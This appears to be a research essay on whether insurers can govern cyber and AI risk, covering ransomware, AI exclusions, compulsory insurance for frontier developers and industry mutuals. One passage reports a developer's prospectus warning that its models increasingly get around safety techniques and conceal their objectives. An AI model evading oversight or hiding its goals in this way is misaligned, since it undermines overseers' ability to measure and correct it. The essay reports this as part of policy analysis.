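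Baker and Shortland observed the same change and were less impressed. Underwriters told them that customers could meet the authentication requirement by switching on a feature in software they already had. Insurers also suspected that the requirement would not outlast the hard market. The first point is a weak objection, because a second proof of identity protects directly against a stolen password, however easy it is to switch on.

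The market has since softened, making it possible to check the suspicion about the hard market. Lockton's *Cyber Insurance Market Update*, which Insurance Times dates to February 2026, reports that premiums fell by an average of 11% in 2025 and cover broadened, even as incidents reached record levels. GuidePoint Security, whose figures appear in *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026), counted 7,515 publicly reported ransomware attacks in 2025, 58% more than the year before.

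Yet insurers have not dropped all their demands. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists agreed minimum controls, such as multi-factor authentication, among the improvements in cyber insurance. Lockton's *Carriers showing more discipline even as competition continues* describes insurers looking at customers' security controls in more detail while the market still favours buyers. Both accounts come from people who sell or arrange insurance, and neither shows how many applicants an insurer turns away for weak security. Trout and colleagues also warn that competition in a buyers' market can weaken underwriters' ability to encourage good practice. The Geneva Association (2026), the insurers' think tank, warns that "market realities may blunt" the governance role of cyber insurance.

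It is harder to tell whether the demands reduced losses. Trout (2025) reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the loss ratio in cyber insurance, which is claims divided by premiums, rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and then returned to its earlier level. The drop could mean fewer or cheaper claims, but higher premiums also lower the ratio. Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm, attributes the surge to hackers taking advantage of the sudden shift to working from home during the pandemic.

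The later figures are more suggestive. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* reports that most cyber insurers maintained their underwriting results while prices fell. If the price of the same cover drops by 11% and the loss ratio does not change, the average cost of claims must have dropped by 11% too. Better security among policyholders would explain that, but so would a change in who buys insurance. The results may also be overstated, because Lockton finds that claims from 2023 and 2024 are getting materially worse as they develop. A better test would compare attacks on similar firms before and after their insurers imposed a requirement.

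### Is limiting the damage a form of regulation?

Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham had already argued that scholars expected too much of insurers. They observe that most of what insurers do about moral hazard only restores some of the care that insurance removed, which they call damage control. To count as regulation, insurance would have to result in fewer losses than there would be without it, and they think insurers face too many obstacles to do this often. Trout reports that they also object to counting deductibles as a tool, arguing that a deductible is simply the absence of insurance for part of the loss. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour considerably.

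Baker and Shortland accept part of the criticism. Their own history shows that prevention is often unprofitable for insurers, and they say that cyber insurers made only selective efforts to improve security. But they argue that insurers also govern when they provide rules, experts and procedures for handling losses, and when they press the government to act against criminals.

Abraham and Schwarcz ask whether insurance reduces harm to society overall. Baker and Shortland mostly answer a different question, by describing what insurers organise and why. Their description is persuasive, and it explains why insurers who neglected prevention spent so much on recovery. But it can't show that the critics are wrong about harm. The history of ransomware is some of the critics' best evidence, because the procedures that helped each victim also rewarded the attackers.

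The critics do have to count the reply's point that quick recovery reduces the harm from each attack. Insurance could therefore lower total harm even if it leads to more attacks. If insurers' response services reduced the average harm per attack by 30%, for example, total harm would fall unless insurance also increased the number of attacks by more than about 43%. Nobody has measured either figure, and many attacks would have happened without insurance, because cryptocurrency and safe havens for criminals made extortion easier.

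### What governments can add

Ransomware can also hit many policyholders at once, and pooling gives an insurer little protection against such correlated losses. In July 2021 an attack on Kaseya, whose software other companies use to manage computers remotely, affected up to 1,500 businesses. Mott and colleagues report that it forced 800 Co-op supermarkets in Sweden to close because their tills would not open.

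Insurers have so far survived such events. Trout puts the insured losses from NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack in 2017, at $3 billion, yet the industry's cyber loss ratio that year was only 32.4%, partly because cyber policies had low limits and many exclusions. The drug maker Merck sought more than $1 billion for NotPetya under its property insurance. Insurers responded by writing clearer exclusions for attacks by states, so their customers bear those losses.

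In *The Government Behind Insurance Governance* (2022), Baker and Shortland ask how governments have kept other difficult risks insurable. They compare six insurance markets and group public support into three kinds: regulating the risky activity, investing public money in reducing the risk, and sharing the losses. They find that private governance struggled when a market grew too big for informal coordination or when the worst possible losses increased. Some governments then prioritized keeping business going, while others prioritized containing the danger.

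Nuclear power, which Trout describes in a separate study, is an example of regulation and loss-sharing working together. In the 1950s, utilities were reluctant to build reactors because they could not get affordable insurance. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which clarified who would be liable for an accident, required operators to buy insurance, and had the government cover losses above a set amount. Insurers formed a pool that took on a limited share of the risk. The pool inspects each plant and charges more for those it rates as less safe, and its ratings correlate with the public regulator's. Government support gave private insurers a reason and a means to monitor their customers.

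Cyber insurance would be harder to support in this way. There are few reactors, and all are licensed, whereas at least four million American firms had cyber insurance in 2020, according to Woods and colleagues. Criminals, unlike reactors, can also respond to the terms of a policy. Britain has public reinsurance schemes for terrorism and flooding, and the law firm DAC Beachcroft discusses a similar "Cyber Re". If such a scheme reimbursed ransoms, criminals might ask for more.

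Baker and Shortland want to make ransomware less profitable. They would have victims report ransom demands and payments to the government, and would protect companies that cooperate with the police from some of the resulting liability. They model this protection on what governments have offered developers of polluted industrial land. A company with less to fear from a lawsuit could more easily refuse a ransom demand or bargain slowly, as kidnap negotiators do.

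Some evidence suggests that pressure from the authorities changes what criminals do. After the American government stepped up its efforts in 2021, gangs shifted from the largest companies towards medium-sized ones, although the number of attacks stayed high. Woods and colleagues point out that the legal protection, which would keep investigators' findings out of court, would help companies learn from attacks but make it harder for customers to win damages from a company that had protected their data poorly. They suggest requiring companies that are attacked to record and share specific evidence in return for the protection.

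## Artificial intelligence: what the theory predicts and what insurers are doing

Baker does not appear to have published a developed position on insuring AI. UConn Law's 2025 conference programme, *AI, Insurance Law, and Regulation*, lists him on a panel about how insurance should influence AI and the law of AI. In 2018 he and Benedict Dellaert wrote about automated financial advice, but they focused on what public regulators need to know about it. Applying his seven tools to AI is therefore an inference from his work, and the forecasts and proposals about AI insurance come from other people.

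### What an insurer could see

Each of an insurer's tools works only if the insurer can get certain information. The buyer might be a developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, or a hospital whose doctors use AI to help read scans.

| Tool | Developer of frontier models | Hospital that uses an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based pricing | Needs to know how far a precaution lowers the chance of a large claim. Tests help, but there are few past claims. | Needs error rates on the hospital's own patients. Possible if the hospital records outcomes. |
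| Underwriting | Needs training plans, security arrangements and internal uses of models. Possible only if the developer gives access. | Needs a list of the systems staff use. Easy to ask for, hard to check. |
| Contract design | Needs the size of the worst plausible loss. Largely unknown. | Needs the usual size of malpractice claims. Insurers have this. |
| Claims management | Needs records of what the model did. The developer holds them. | Needs to know what the system advised and what the doctor then did. Possible if the hospital keeps both. |
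| Loss prevention | Needs to know which precautions work on models that change within months. Partly possible through testing. | Needs to know whether doctors check the output. Possible through inspection. |
| Research and education | Needs incident reports from rival developers. Possible only if they share them. | Needs incidents from many hospitals. A large malpractice insurer has them in its claims files. |
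| Engagement with public regulators | Needs evidence that a safeguard deserves to be compulsory. Scarce so far. | Needs the same evidence. Claims files could supply it. |

The hospital is the easier customer, partly because, according to an industry source in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, ordinary malpractice policies already cover doctors who use AI. The insurer can also compare missed diagnoses with and without the system. But the hospital itself may not know that a doctor consults a chatbot on a personal phone. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, treats this lack of information as the market's central failure, since insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the controls those customers describe exist.

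Hospitals that buy the same AI system can also have the same accident. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives an example from manufacturing, where one badly calibrated AI vision system passes an entire defective production run and causes thousands of identical claims.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 hospitals, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. On average it pays $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the chance that it pays more than $50 million in a given year is below 1 in 1,000. If one flaw in a shared system causes all the claims, the chance that it pays $1 billion in a given year is about 1 in 100. So the insurer has to know how many of its customers share a supplier as well as how careful each of them is.

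Insurers have few past claims involving frontier developers to learn from, but they can learn about a developer's risks before any loss. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that experts can cheaply attack a live AI system to find its weaknesses, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants insurers to look at the computing power behind a model, its safety test results and how widely the developer deploys it. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, also expects insurers to reassess a developer whenever it starts a major training run.

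However, the tests may become less informative. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warns in its October 2026 prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company says its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result". An insurer that relied on the developer's own tests would miss the same problems those tests missed.

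### Exclusions and new policies

Most AI cover is still silent coverage, meaning that a new risk is covered under an older policy that neither names nor excludes it. According to a report cited by Insurance Business, more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is silent, although such exposure is hard to measure because no policy names it.

Insurers have begun to remove cover for AI. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy language for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal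 and advertising injury, and the third applies to cover for products and completed work.

By the end of July 2026, the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had counted 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions, up from none a year earlier, and 2,369 of them were in force. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) explains that these are records of regulatory filings. One insurer can appear in many states, and it may not add the exclusion to every policy it sells. That would help explain why Josephine Wolff of Tufts University told EconoFact (2026) in April that most insurers had not excluded AI from their general liability policies. She added that insurers had seen few AI claims so far.

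Some exclusions go further than the standard forms. The lawyers Gray and Mills describe "absolute" exclusions that apply to machine learning and automated decisions of any kind. By late 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025).

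Affirmative coverage is insurance that names a new risk and pays for losses from it. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and some underwriters at Lloyd's now cover losses from chatbot errors. Start-ups such as Armilla, Testudo and Vouch also compete in this market, which is small. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to underwriters, says that most companies have not bought an AI policy (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Wolff notes in Tufts Now that most of these policies are narrow, and that older policies may already have covered many of the same risks.

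The AI exclusions came before any full replacement for the coverage they removed. Rosanes reports that no "admitted" product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, yet fills the gap. By contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when the Insurance Services Office dealt with cyber risk in general liability policies.

The largest developers cannot buy as much insurance as they want. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI's insurance might not cover the lawsuits it could face. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. Its prospectus adds that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover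 a catastrophic AI incident. The settlement is better evidence of a shortage than this warning, because companies list even unlikely dangers in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

### Why a broad exclusion ends the insurer's interest

A broad AI exclusion has the same effect as the gun exclusions in home insurance. If a hospital's policy excludes every loss that involves AI, the insurer saves nothing when doctors check the system's output more carefully, so it has no reason to offer a discount for checking, inspect the hospital or study which systems fail. Silent coverage leaves the insurer with money at stake, but the insurer won't ask about AI if it hasn't noticed the risk.

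Riedenstein, a technology policy researcher, thinks the retreat could make AI safer anyway, because companies without cover will want safer systems and better controls. That is plausible for a large company that can judge the systems it buys and has plenty to lose, but less so for a small firm that would go bankrupt before it paid a large judgment, or for one that doesn't know it has lost its cover.

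The standard wording is also so broad that a contractor who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on the whole project. Careful checking would make a claim less likely but would not restore the cover. The contractor might therefore avoid AI even for tasks where it would prevent mistakes.

An insurer could instead exclude AI by default and sell the cover back to customers who meet its conditions. Gray and Mills say that such additions to a policy may require testing, audits and limits on automated decisions. Used this way, an exclusion gives the insurer bargaining power. John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, has asked for a more nuanced approach than broad exclusions, which he says could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns its money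 by arranging cover, so it has a financial interest in whether insurers exclude AI.

### Will insurers reward safety?

Schwarcz and Wolff think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI coverage in ways that encourage firms to reduce safety risks. Wolff explains in Tufts Now that past losses are a weak guide to future ones, because the technology changes quickly, firms use it for many purposes, and nobody collects incident data in a standard form. She expects AI to be harder to insure than cyber risk was, but thinks disclosure rules could widen the range of risks insurers can price.

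Trout is more hopeful. He argues that frontier developers take too little care even without insurance, because they are racing for a huge market, their rivals benefit from any safety research they publish, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt them before they had paid their victims. He concludes that insurance can make them more careful than they are now, even if it also creates some moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but says he finished the research before he joined and that the firm did not fund it.

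He also argues that insurers don't need to price each developer accurately. A premium that rises only with a developer's size and the scale of its deployment would still make rapid expansion more expensive. This is a good answer to the claim that crude pricing is useless, but it only partly answers Schwarcz and Wolff. Careful and careless developers may both grow more slowly, but neither gets a lower premium for a precaution the insurer can't see. Trout therefore also wants disclosure rules.

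Trout also accepts the sceptics' point that an insurer may find it cheaper to hire lawyers who keep damaging evidence out of court than to prevent harm. He proposes making developers liable for certain catastrophes even if no one can prove negligence, so that insurers would gain less from hiding a mistake. He cites the precedent of workers' compensation, which in the 1910s made employers liable for accidents at work. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Insurers' inspectors and engineers worked to reduce injuries, but machinery was also improving, and the figure does not separate the two.

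Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that affirmative coverage for AI will grow as cyber insurance did, which started tiny and became an American market worth $16.6 billion. They want courts to expect this growth and to consider each kind of AI liability separately. A ruling on bodily injury, for example, need not decide how other losses are treated.

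The new exclusions do not refute them, since insurers also excluded cyber losses from older policies while the cyber insurance market grew. But a market's growth is weak evidence that it will make anyone safer. CSIS observes that cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security controls. Abraham expects plenty of AI insurance, which is consistent with the doubts he and Schwarcz have raised about how well insurance regulates.

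The law could also create too much liability for insurance to cover cheaply. Many scholars favour strict liability for companies that sell AI, because victims will struggle to prove that an opaque system was defective or its maker negligent. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, replies that many victims already have health insurance. If the seller's liability insurance covers the same injuries, customers pay for both policies, through health premiums and higher prices. They are better off only if strict liability prevents enough injuries to justify the cost of the extra insurance. Geistfeld, also at New York University, is the Reporter for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, so his view may carry weight with courts.

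Geistfeld's argument is strongest for ordinary injuries to insured customers. It is weaker when an AI system harms people who never bought it, or destroys property that no other policy covers. Trout's proposal is also narrower than the one Geistfeld criticizes, because only for catastrophes would it remove the need to prove negligence.

### Should developers have to buy insurance?

No American law yet appears to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance for the harm their models cause. Weil proposes such a requirement as an alternative to independent verification organisations, which are private auditors that a government would license to certify AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire these auditors. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot scheme with up to five of them.

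Under these schemes the developer typically chooses and pays its auditor. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had an incentive to be lenient because issuers of securities could choose another agency. A government could revoke the licences of lenient auditors, but to identify them it would need the same expertise it was relying on auditors to provide. An insurer, by contrast, loses money if it misjudges a developer. With insurance, the government would only have to set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims.

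Baker's research suggests the objection that developers required to buy insurance could still choose the insurer that asks the fewest questions. D&O insurers also had their own money at stake, but they hardly monitored companies after the sale because managers could go elsewhere. Weil answers that an insurer that charges too little loses money. That pressure is weak when claims are rare, since a lenient insurer could collect premiums for years before it learned of its mistake. Weil himself says that bearing the risk is necessary but not sufficient for good verification, and he would make developers keep part of each loss.

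### A loss larger than the insurer

Compulsory insurance is least effective against the largest catastrophes, because an insurer can lose no more than its capital. Suppose a developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its insurer has $20 billion in capital. The average harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's average loss is only $20 million. A precaution that halves the risk and costs $100 million a year would save society $500 million a year but save the insurer only $10 million, so the insurer has no financial reason to demand it.

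Nuclear power is the usual precedent. In a 2024 study of it, Trout proposed making frontier AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and requiring them to insure against that liability. He now adds that nuclear insurers once estimated the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 per year of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. The estimate in the latest government report at the time was one in 20,000. The comparison suggests that insurers can judge a rare risk with little data when they know they are covering it. But the nuclear insurers covered only a limited share of the loss, on reactors whose designs changed slowly.

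Weil accepts that no private insurer could pay for the worst outcomes, and notes that Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. His insurance requirement covers only harms that private capital can pay for. For larger harms, he suggests copying a later part of the nuclear scheme, under which every reactor operator must contribute after an accident at any reactor.

If ten AI developers each owed up to $50 billion after a catastrophe, the precaution in the example would save the developers and the insurer a combined $260 million a year, more than it costs. But the developer that had to pay for it would save only $25 million of that, so the others would need some way to make it take the precaution or to share the cost.

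Weil proposes further remedies for extreme risks. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones, public officials would monitor the risks that premiums leave out, and courts would award punitive damages for near misses. He also argues that the precautions against ordinary and extreme losses largely overlap, such as better protection against model theft and closer monitoring of AI agents. An insurer might well require these precautions, but it would pay for them only to the extent that they saved it money, and the worst risks may call for much more.

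### What a mutual could solve

Trout prefers a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers. It would directly address the problem of the ten developers, since each would have a stake in how careful the others are and could demand care by contract. Members might also disclose more to a mutual than to a commercial insurer, as large law firms do. The mutual could pay for safety research that no single developer would fund, and it would be more independent than a captive, an insurer that a company sets up to cover itself. Trout says Google and Microsoft already use captives.

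A mutual would not create enough capital. Law-firm mutuals depend on commercial insurers for their largest losses, which are the losses commercial insurers least want to cover for AI. There are also few frontier developers, so pooling would do little to spread the risk. If five members each paid $2 billion a year, they would need five years of premiums to pay for a single $50 billion loss, and a flaw common to several models could cause more than one such loss.

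The members would have to trust each other with training plans and security weaknesses while competing for the same customers. The richest might prefer their own captive insurers, and the least careful might stay out unless the law made them join. A mutual also answers to its members, who might agree on standards that suit them all but leave the public exposed or keep new competitors out. American law exempts insurance from much of federal antitrust law but not from the rules against boycotts, so the mutual could not turn developers away arbitrarily, according to Trout.

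If developers will not form a mutual, Trout proposes that the government require them to buy catastrophe cover and more or less force insurers to provide it through a joint company. He expects this to bring higher premiums and a more hostile relationship with developers. Such a company would have less need to please its customers than a D&O insurer does, because they could not buy the cover elsewhere.
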